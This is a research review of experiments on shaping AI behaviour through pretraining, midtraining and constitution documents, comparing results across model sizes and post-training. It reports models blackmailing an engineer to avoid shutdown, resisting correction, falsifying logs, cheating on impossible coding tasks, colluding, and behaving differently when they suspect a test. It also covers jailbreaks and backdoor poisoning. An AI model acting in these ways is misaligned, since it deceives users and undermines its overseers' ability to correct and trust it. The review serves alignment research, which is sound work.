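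This is weak evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share, and so that a fixed set might keep working as the corpus grows. The filter removed much text unrelated to how AI systems behave, so less text may have competed with the documents in the first place. Also, if 5 billion tokens were already more than enough, the share would make little difference at that amount but could still matter a great deal at a lower one.

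The kind of document mattered. The team replaced the aligned documents in midtraining with classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. The novels reduced misalignment far less, even though they totaled about 880 million tokens instead of the usual 500 million. A scaling law for documents about AI would need a better unit than the token, since most tokens in a novel describe plot and scenery.

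### The cost in ability, and a test the method failed

Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% with aligned documents throughout, and to 47% when the documents came late. Some individual scores fell further. With documents throughout, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI lost as much on PIQA, so the cause may be the synthetic text in general rather than its message about good behaviour. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but 11 points on two tests seems more than minimal, although without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is noise.

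Pretraining on the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The team fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on documents about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

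A large difference in the alignment prior disappeared after a small amount of harmful training, while 728 million tokens of neutral training left the difference intact. As with the planted beliefs in the agent experiments, the content of the later data seems to matter more than the amount.

On a personality questionnaire about traits such as manipulativeness, the base model trained with documents about aligned AI scored somewhat better than the one trained on unfiltered data, but post-training removed most of the difference.

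### Content or timing

Tice and colleagues present the result as a reason to work on alignment during pretraining. A commenter on the first public draft doubted that pretraining mattered much. The commenter suggested that the model improved because it read documents that closely resemble the test, and that fine-tuning an ordinary base model on the same documents before post-training would have worked as well. The commenter gave this explanation a probability of about one half and pointed to the stories, which had much less effect although the model also read them before post-training.

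The late-insertion results partly support this. Adding the documents in an extra final stage is almost exactly the proposed experiment, and the result was within about 2 points of adding them throughout. So where the documents appear in base training matters little for the final rate, at least with this much post-training. The textbook questions are evidence against the stronger claim that the effect depends on a close match between documents and test, though Tice and colleagues suggest that a weaker match may be a main reason the stories did worse, along with their lower density.

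This study did not include a model given the same content as example conversations during SFT, a comparison that would show whether the method needs pretraining-style documents. *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a 120-billion-parameter model, lists the same missing comparison among its limitations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), removing demonstrations of the desired behaviour from the documents weakened their effect.

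If content is what matters, a developer would need to know how much safety data to add at the end of pretraining, and whether its effect lasts through post-training that is hundreds of times longer, rather than how much safety data a corpus of 15 trillion tokens requires.

### Reasons to expect more or less at larger scale

Every main model in the study had the same size and was trained on nearly the same amount of data, so the results cannot show whether the effect grows with scale. Because each model took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $35,000, the team chose to compare more kinds of data rather than more sizes or repeated runs. Post-training included no reinforcement learning. The two-choice questions test a model's answers about what an AI would do, and models this small cannot handle the long tasks needed to test their actual behavior.

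Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who has written in favour of the method since 2023, thinks it will probably keep helping as models become more capable. Dearnaley's first argument is that human values are too detailed to fit in a short constitution or a fine-tuning set, while pretraining can include an enormous number of worked examples. These would help less capable models most, since a very capable one could presumably deduce the details. The second argument concerns the order of training. Reinforcement learning gives a model sparse feedback, and a model that only pretends to be aligned can earn the same rewards as one that is. If a pretending character takes hold early in post-training, later training may not remove it, and developers may not notice it. The likelihood of each character before reinforcement learning begins would then matter most, and next-token prediction can change that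 likelihood with feedback on every token.

Dearnaley also treats the effect as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that influences the conclusions of any reasoner, however capable. Dearnaley concedes that a more capable model may learn more from the rest of its training, so the prior might matter for a shorter time. Dearnaley also acknowledges having no data on large models when making the argument.

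Post-training brought the two models closer together, multiplying the odds of a misaligned choice by 0.86 for the unfiltered model and by 1.4 for the model pretrained with documents about aligned AI. Two Bayesian reasoners with different priors who see the same evidence should multiply their odds by the same factor, leaving the ratio between their odds unchanged. The convergence would be expected if further training gradually weakened the prior. With much more post-training, the difference could shrink a great deal, even if a larger model starts with a stronger prior.

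Some readers of Turner's post expected the effect to fade with capability for another reason. A very capable system could work out for itself that deception and power are useful, whatever it had read. The reply in the same discussion was that knowing about deception is harmless in itself, and that the danger is text that teaches a model that AI systems deceive. The disagreement is about whether advanced models will still act out characters learned from text or will mostly reason from their goals, and single-letter answers from a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle that.

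Stronger models also have less room for improvement, at least on this test. OLMo-3 7B, a model of similar size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time with the AI assistant prompt, close to the 12.4% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. OLMo-3 had far more pretraining and more extensive post-training. GPT-5.2, told to be helpful, harmless and honest, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. The documents could lower that rate by less than one percentage point, so only a harder test could show whether they still affect how often such a model chooses misaligned actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such a test, which uses the same set of documents.

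## Adding alignment data from the start of pretraining, at different budgets

In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, adding documents about aligned AI only at the end of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared adding a different kind of text early and late, at two pretraining budgets. On some of its tests, the advantage of starting early was much greater at the larger budget.

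### Reflections inside ordinary documents

The team inserted short first-person comments, called reflections, into about 10% of the existing web documents rather than adding new ones. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had labelled harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of benign ones. To write each reflection, a language model read the document up to a random point, along with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and governance. It then commented on the text in the voice of someone who holds the constitution's values, citing articles where they applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

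A special marker comes before each reflection, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. The model is supposed to learn a character with these values during pretraining. Fine-tuning is then meant to attach the assistant to that character, a step the team calls persona binding.

They trained five versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the same five versions with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The first version had no reflections. The second also had none, and it did not learn from the harmful documents. The third had reflections from the first token. The fourth had them only in midtraining, which here means the final stage of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. The fifth had them in both places. The third and fourth versions used the same reflections.

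All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers, again citing the constitution. There was no DPO or reinforcement learning.

The team then tested the models in three ways. The first test, AI Risk, consists of two-choice dilemmas in which at least one option is a risky behaviour, such as deception or power-seeking. The team checked the risk labels in this existing dataset, found that only 42.8% were clearly correct, and kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. The second, ConstitutionEval, has 678 questions, each with four possible actions. The model has to choose the one that complies with the constitution, without seeing the constitution. A hard subset contains the 217 questions that a small reference model usually got wrong. The third kind of test measures resistance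 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

### What grew and what did not

The table shows how many percentage points better the early-start model did than two of the other versions.

| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk | midtraining only | about 4 | about 19 |
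| AI Risk | no reflections | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| ConstitutionEval, hard subset | midtraining only | about 7 | about 14 |
| ConstitutionEval, hard subset | no reflections | about 6 | about 18 |
| ConstitutionEval, all questions | no reflections | about 11 | 11.5 |

On AI Risk, adding reflections only in midtraining gave no benefit at the larger scale. At that scale, the top-ranked values were truthfulness and justice for the early-start models, and learning and creativity for the other versions. At the smaller scale, all five versions had nearly the same ranking.

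The early start did not help with every risk. In dilemmas about corrigibility, where the risky option is to resist humans who want to change the AI's behaviour or goals, the 3-billion-parameter model without reflections made the fewest risky choices. A better average would not reassure a developer who mainly wants to be able to correct a model.

At both scales, the midtraining version resisted jailbreaks as well as the early-start version or slightly better, and both did better than the models without reflections. In a preliminary report on the smaller models, the team had said that the early start was safer. A reader pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant and came mainly from one benchmark, and the team agreed that the tests were close to saturated. The advantage disappeared in the full study, which used more and harder attacks.

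### Floors, ceilings and single runs

Two scales cannot establish the shape of a trend, and each version seems to have had only one training run. The published error margins cover variation between test questions but not between random seeds. In Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiments, runs that differed only in their seed sometimes ended tens of points apart. The five versions are also not fully independent. The midtraining version branched off from the run without reflections, and the version with reflections in both places branched off from the early-start run, so the result at each scale depends on a single pretraining run with early reflections.

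Model size and training data also increased together. The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many tokens, so they used about nine times the compute. Because the share of annotated documents stayed the same, the number of reflections rose from 10 million to 51 million, and the reflection tokens per parameter roughly tripled, from 0.3 to 0.9. The architecture changed as well. The growth on AI Risk could come from the larger network, the longer training or the larger number of reflections. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would help separate these causes. By the team's figures, each run would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for each of the larger models.

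The small models may have been too weak for the tests. On AI Risk, all five made the risky choice between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. Guessing would give at least 50%, and more if many dilemmas have two risky options, so these models may have understood little of the dilemmas. On ConstitutionEval, the small model without reflections scored 26%, and guessing would give 25%. If a model needs some level of ability before its answers can show its values, the effect would appear to grow with scale even if the reflections had influenced both models equally.

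But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the small early-start model reached 37% on ConstitutionEval. On the hard subset it scored 35%, while the other four scored between 27% and 29%. The early reflections evidently taught it something that it could use on ConstitutionEval but not on the other test.

The large early-start model scored 66.7% on ConstitutionEval, and stronger models from other developers score above 90% without seeing the constitution, so a ceiling is not a concern. However, the flat result on the full test depends partly on the measure. The early start multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 at the smaller scale and 1.6 at the larger one, so the effect did not grow by that measure. But it reduced errors, relative to the model without reflections, by about 15% at the smaller scale and 26% at the larger one.

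Averaged over the five larger models, two of the eight jailbreak attack sets succeeded on fewer than 1% of prompts, so no version had much room to do better. Only the strongest attacks could have revealed an advantage that grew with scale.

### The gap appears during fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter models hardly differed. The early-start base model made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the one without reflections, and fine-tuning widened the gap to 18.2 points. On ConstitutionEval, the gap widened from 2.8 to 11.5 points. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the differences were instead largest between base models and shrank after post-training. The reflections may have taught the model about a character that plain-text questions do not elicit.

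The early start's special advantage on AI Risk also depended on the style of the fine-tuning data. It disappeared when the team used the original answers to the same prompts instead of answers written in the style of the reflections. The growth from 4 to 19 points therefore came from combining early reflections with matching fine-tuning. The share of safety conversations mattered much less, and the early-start models kept their lead on AI Risk and ConstitutionEval as it varied from 0% to 60%.

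To test whether content from pretraining reaches the assistant, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution and fine-tuned on the rest. They then gave the model prompts for which the reference answer cites that article. Across five articles tested this way, the early-start model cited the missing article on average 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the model without reflections never cited it.

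The citations must have come from pretraining, since the model had no other source for them. The comparison model's zero is less informative, because its training data did not include the article, so it could not have learned the number. The article that the early-start model did not cite was also one that the reflections rarely mentioned. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant can cite material that appeared only in its pretraining data, but not that it acts on that material. Repeating the test on the midtraining version, which was trained on the same citations later, would show whether the early start matters for this kind of transfer.

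The team also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores on AI Risk and ConstitutionEval got worse for every version, but the early-start models kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every version. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to about 2%. Evidently, an advantage in choosing between actions can last through training that makes models refuse harmful requests less often.

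### Starting later than the first token

The comparison covers only two starting points, the first token and the final stage. Reflections that began a fifth of the way through might have done just as well. Timing was also not the only difference, because the late version put all the reflections into a short stage with a falling learning rate and learned only from the reflections in the annotated documents, not from the surrounding text.

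*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested intermediate starting points by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text with harmful content removed. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, the training data also included harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, tags that mark harmful text. A fourth model never received these additions.

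No starting point was best on every test. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% was best. But starting at the first token was best when the researchers used the tags to steer the model, discarding continuations that the model itself rated as likely to be harmful. The internal representations of safe and harmful text were also easiest to separate in models that had seen the tags from the beginning.

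A model that starts training on safety data later also sees less of it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. The researchers note that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. They mainly measured compliance with harmful requests, and for that behaviour both studies suggest that a developer need not add safety data from the first token. Neither study shows whether the best starting point changes with scale, because this one used only one model size and the other tested no intermediate start.

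### Safety judgements at four model sizes

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of reflection on models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They split pretraining documents into segments of at most 100 words and inserted a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. During SFT, the model then learned to judge its own answers in the same way and to stop when the verdict was "unsafe". A comparison model learned to make such judgments only during SFT.

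At 1.7 billion parameters, the model that had practised in pretraining recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the comparison model, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. The models that had practised in pretraining resisted attacks better at all four sizes. But the comparison models quickly got better at classifying answers as size increased, so the benefit of pretraining for classification shrank, though some remained at 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the task well enough from limited post-training data, and that a developer might need to add verdicts only to a later part of pretraining.

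This is the opposite of the trend on AI Risk. A ceiling may explain part of the difference, since a classifier that already finds 91% of unsafe answers cannot improve much. The tasks also differ, because post-training gave both models direct practice at judging whether an answer is safe, while nothing in the persona experiment's post-training targeted the dilemmas. Pretraining data may matter more for behaviour that post-training does not cover, and perhaps increasingly so with scale.

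The protection also depended on the developer's control over later training. In the main tests of fine-tuning attacks, the developer mixed a few of the original examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attacks' success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%.

### Removing knowledge at several sizes

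In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the effect of removing data over a wider range of model sizes, but for knowledge rather than dispositions. They removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding individual medical tokens and keeping the rest of the document. They trained each model on a compute-optimal amount of data, so model size and the amount of data again increased together.

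They expressed the effect as a slowdown, the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Both figures grew with scale. On two medical exams, the largest token-filtered model did about as well as guessing.

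Such large numbers can come from a modest difference in learning rates. If the loss on medical text falls with compute C as C^(−β) without the filter and C^(−β′) with it, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β′/β)

The slowdown grows with compute whenever the filtered model improves more slowly than the unfiltered one. If β′ is half of β, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows, but it falls further behind the unfiltered model. A model's absolute ability matters more than this gap to a developer worried about what the model can do.

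That distinction helps reconcile the result with a warning in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) that filters must become more accurate as models grow. The warning relies on Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a backdoor at every model size. If a filter misses 1% of 25,000 harmful documents, 250 remain. In a corpus ten times as large, the same filter would leave 2,500, and its error rate would have to fall to 0.1% to leave 250 again. The argument assumes that harmful knowledge behaves like a backdoor, which neither study tested.

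Shilov and colleagues propose confining harmful knowledge to one part of the network instead of filtering it out. During training, text labelled as harmful updates only a small, reserved part, which the developer deletes afterwards. Unlabelled harmful text tends to update the same part, so the method tolerates some labelling errors. They tested it by removing Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but, after the deletion, was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, with training data increasing in proportion. These models are tiny, and learning a language is very different from learning how to behave.

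A model can sometimes infer deleted facts from the remaining data. In an artificial medical world, Li and colleagues deleted every statement of how to cause a harmful outcome but kept statements of what each drug does. A 135-million-parameter model still inferred how to cause the harmful outcomes, and 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start of its answer succeeded. Deleting every mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary medical questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. When the researchers deleted only the statements of how to cause harm and included safety verdicts in the remaining text, 7.6% of the attacks succeeded and accuracy was 75.0%.

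## OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

The earlier experiments with safety text did not include reinforcement learning, now a substantial part of post-training at the leading developers. In March 2026, OpenAI published a test that did. A team led by Tomek Korbak trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on the documents of Tice and colleagues, then put it through a reasoning pipeline that imitates the one for commercial models. The documents affected the model's answers to questions that closely resembled them. On more realistic tests, whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly made little difference.

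### Three models without safety training

The team made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. The aligned-document model was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and the misaligned-document model on the same amount of text in which an AI chooses the misaligned action. The baseline was trained on neither set.

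All three then went through the same SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could strengthen or interfere with the effect of the documents. The results therefore describe models trained only to be helpful, and safety training can change behaviour greatly. In a separate post, OpenAI describes testing o3, another of its reasoning models, in a scenario that tempts a model to falsify logs. o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in its reinforcement learning on capabilities and in 0.7% by its release.

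The documents were the only data in their training stage. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the original study, has observed that safety researchers who don't mix in data the model has already seen often run into incoherence and forgetting. The three models here showed no sign of either problem. They did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and programming contests, with scores normal for their size and training.

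### Questions close to the documents

In every test, the models reasoned before they answered or acted. The first group of tests used the two-choice questions from the original study. The aligned-document model scored best, followed by the baseline and then the misaligned-document model. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which the documents did not target.

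This order is consistent with what Tice and colleagues found when they added misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, as OpenAI did. Those finished models were less well aligned than their baseline. In their main result, the finished model was better aligned after misaligned documents than after none, but those documents were spread throughout pretraining.

The smaller gaps could reflect an equally strong effect, because all three of OpenAI's models scored much higher than those in the original study, and the same change in odds moves a score that is already high by fewer points. OpenAI gives the original scores as about 60% aligned choices for the model trained on misaligned documents and 75% for the one trained on aligned documents, figures that apparently come from an early draft. The final version has 73% and 88% with the AI assistant prompt, which is also a gap of 15 points.

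During reinforcement learning, the scores of the aligned-document model and the baseline stayed level or fell slightly, while the misaligned-document model's score rose and then fell. OpenAI concludes that the harm from misaligned documents tends to disappear during reasoning training, but it also reports a clear difference between the three models on these questions. Because the misaligned-document model's score did not fall steadily, it gives little idea of what longer training would do.

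### Chat evaluations

The second group contained seven tests of how the model responds in conversation. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception. The model wrote a new final reply, and a second model checked the first model's reasoning for signs of deception. Three more tests checked for broadly harmful answers, for sabotage of human oversight, and for misaligned reasoning in response to 150 questions about the model's goals and preferences.

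The aligned-document and misaligned-document models scored similarly on these five tests but differed on the other two. The aligned-document model behaved better in a scenario where the model faces replacement and has a strong incentive to blackmail someone. The misaligned-document model did better on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, which contains difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health and law. Its answers are graded on qualities such as respect for human agency and concern for long-term outcomes.

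Both models did at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail scenario and the Alignment Generalization Benchmark.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although the training included no safety tasks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites the study as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment, but only the blackmail result and the slight decline on the two-choice questions support this.

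### Agentic evaluations

In the tests least like the documents, the models had to carry out tasks. Some came from a suite by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and measured covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others were coding problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve, so a model could pass the automatic checks only by cheating.

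The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The aligned-document model scored best on tests of collusion between AI agents and of log falsification, but worst on a test of verifying long documents. With only one training run for each model, these differences could easily be noise. If the documents had no effect, the aligned-document model would still come first on about a third of the tests.

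A non-significant average doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But a developer who relied on the two-choice questions would have expected the aligned documents to make agents safer, and the agentic tests gave no good evidence that they did.

### A salient topic or a learned disposition

The aligned-document and misaligned-document models were trained on the same amount of text at the same point in training and went through the same later stages, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. That behavior had no consistent effect outside the two-choice questions, which counts against the idea that the models learned a general disposition to behave well or badly from the documents.

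Something the two sets of documents share does seem to have helped in conversation. OpenAI suggests that both made alignment more salient, so the model became more likely to recognise situations where an AI might deceive people or escape oversight. It might then need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This would explain why documents about misbehaving AI helped as much as documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own puzzling result with misaligned documents.

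The experiment can't confirm that the topic caused the benefit, because the baseline had no extra training. The benefit could also have come from 340 million more tokens of coherent prose on any subject. A fourth model trained on the same amount of unrelated text would have tested this, and Baines and colleagues included such a control in their later work.

It is also unclear what mathematics and coding tasks could teach a model about good behaviour, however salient the topic is. If salience works by speeding up learning, the three models should start reinforcement learning at about the same level and then separate. If the documents change behaviour directly, the models should differ from the start. A member of the original team said in a public reply that the benefit in chat was especially visible early in reinforcement learning. Either account could produce that pattern, so the scores from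 before reinforcement learning would be the most useful for telling the two accounts apart.

### Recognising a test

The documents may instead have taught the models to recognise alignment tests. They describe many situations like those in such tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises a likely test. OpenAI says future work should control for this.

Reinforcement learning can increase a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even without documents that encourage it. OpenAI reported in its post on o3 that during part of the model's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. But more suspicion didn't reliably produce better behaviour. In several of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or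 rose, even as o3 reasoned more about how it might be graded or monitored.

The document experiment gives mixed evidence for this explanation. The two chat tests on which the documents helped most were both artificial, so they were perhaps easier to recognise as tests than real ChatGPT conversations. But the agentic tests were also artificial, and the documents gave no overall benefit there. An easy first check would be to count how often each of the three models mentioned being tested in its reasoning, although a model can also detect a possible test without writing that down.

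### Dose, timing and erasure

OpenAI also considers whether 340 million tokens were too few. They were enough to change answers to the two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues produced their largest change in a base model with only 500 million tokens in an extra final stage. But a broad change in behaviour may need more text than a change on closely matched questions. OpenAI tested only one amount, so its results don't show whether more of the same documents would have helped. Using a different kind of document might matter more than using more documents. Anthropic, for example, reduced agents' misaligned actions by training on documents about a model's specification, followed by matching fine-tuning.

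OpenAI added the documents at a late stage partly because that is easier to try out. Adding them earlier might make their effect last longer, but the evidence on timing is mixed. In the original study, starting early gave almost the same final result as the extra stage at the end. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that starting early gave a large advantage on moral dilemmas, but only when the fine-tuning data matched the inserted text in style. OpenAI's reasoning tasks did not match the documents in style, so starting early might not have helped.

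The remaining possibility is that the documents created a general disposition and reinforcement learning erased it. To show this, researchers would have to detect the disposition before reinforcement learning and then observe it disappear. OpenAI tracked scores during reinforcement learning, but on the chat and agentic tests it found no consistent difference between aligned and misaligned documents that could have been erased. OpenAI reports that further reinforcement learning affected these scores more than the documents did, which can be true even if the documents' effect remains intact. A disposition could also have faded during SFT, before reinforcement learning began.

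### Why the result can't be assigned to scale

This study differed from the original in many ways besides model size, so it isn't clear evidence that the effect of alignment documents shrinks in larger models.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | the size of o4-mini |
| Aligned text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens, late |
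| Share of the training data in that stage | about 1%, or 50% in the extra final stage | 100% |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | SFT and RLVR, without safety examples |
| Tests | two-choice questions and a personality questionnaire | two-choice questions, chat and agentic tasks |

The tests matter as much as the training when comparing the two studies. The original models were too weak for agentic tasks, so nobody knows whether the documents would have made a 6.9-billion-parameter agent safer. The studies can be compared directly only on the two-choice questions, where the effect survived. OpenAI also doesn't report its model's parameter count or how much compute it used for reinforcement learning, so its result can't be plotted on a scaling curve.

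A later collaboration between Korbak and members of the original team did vary model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special "quarantine" mode, mixed with an equal amount of earlier pretraining data. In the documents, AI systems may behave badly in this mode but behave well outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice under a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

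The method worked in a model of intermediate size but did not work reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters from the same family. This pattern doesn't look like a trend with size, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity to the training settings. If they are right, a single failure at a new size, including OpenAI's, may be due more to the settings than to the size.

### The original team's response

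The original team's reply was more optimistic than OpenAI's conclusion. The team emphasised that the differences on the two-choice questions had lasted through extensive reinforcement learning, and that both kinds of documents had improved behaviour in chat. They also pointed to better scores on some of Apollo's tests, in areas that the documents had targeted more clearly. One of the documents that OpenAI reproduces is about an AI deciding whether to report on another AI, which is close to the test of collusion. But the team picked out these tests once the results were known, and the same model's poor score on long documents deserves equal weight.

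The two groups agreed on the main point. The reply's author accepted that most of the effect probably came from making alignment concepts more salient, not from selecting a character with good traits, and that moving from descriptions of good behaviour to an agent's actions may be difficult. The author expected better documents to have a larger effect, since the team had made this dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question.

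Several of the original authors work at Geodesic Research, a non-profit that Korbak advises. Geodesic now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when a model goes through commercial post-training. Its researchers have moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining and early fine-tuning, which let them work with larger models. They plan to train the resulting models with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks and measure how well the models resist becoming misaligned. For most of this work, they plan to use a 120-billion-parameter model that they consider about as capable as o4-mini.

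## Constitution and specification documents under different kinds of post-training

The documents in OpenAI's test describe AI systems choosing well or badly. Other researchers write documents about a constitution or specification, which sets out how a particular model should behave and often why. They hope to change what the model learns from later training. If an assistant in the fine-tuning data refuses to flatter a user, a model could learn to value honesty or to be curt. Documents that explain the assistant's honesty might make the model more likely to learn to value honesty.

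### Two positive results

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a trivial preference. One set of documents linked a preference for cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The models then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers cream cheese. The documents influenced which broader value the models learned from those conversations.

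A more serious test measured agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something harmful, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goal. Baines and colleagues, who reproduced parts of the work, give the original results. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on about 10,000 examples lowered its misalignment rate from 68% to 48%, and training it on specification documents before fine-tuning lowered the rate to 5%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 14% with fine-tuning alone and to 7% with both.

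Baines and colleagues measured the released models again and found that the documents lowered the rate from 48% to 3% in Qwen2.5 but only from 14% to 11% in Qwen3. Qwen3 had less room to improve, but the contrast is as sharp in odds, which fell by a factor of about 27 in Qwen2.5 and 1.4 in Qwen3. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

The cheese result was less consistent. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models and asked whether documents and conversations together changed a value T by more than their separate effects added up. That requires

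T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The documents about America made several models more pro-American, with or without the conversations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used constitution documents in training its own models. In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar agentic setting the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

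Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents and then on a small, general set of conversations. Fourteen million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution reduced misalignment in the test scenarios, although the stories did not target those scenarios. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models trained on more document tokens did better, but the smaller datasets also differed slightly in content. The researchers expect further gains from more data but say they have no systematic evidence on how the method scales.

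Kutasov and colleagues also put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, one without the documents and three with them. The benefit of the documents lasted, and the models' alignment kept improving. However, this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

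### A clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues tested whether such documents still work when later training is less favourable. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, clerks follow a charter that favours qualified crews who have had less work, and the charter never mentions cost. In another set, clerks choose the cheapest crew. Control models trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

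All models then trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data and 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest, so they fit both motives. The test used voyages where the two motives lead to different crews.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, compared with 37% for the control. After training on the same amount of profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

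The study varied model size and the amount of text separately, which is unusual in this field. The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew. The number before the slash is the rate with charter documents, and the number after it is the rate for the control.

| Model | Document tokens | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% / 9% | 12% / 12% |
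| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% / 29% | 7% / 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% / 22% | 9% / 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% / 40% | 5% / 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% / 26% | 8% / 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% / 43% | 5% / 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% / 37% | 13% / 5% |

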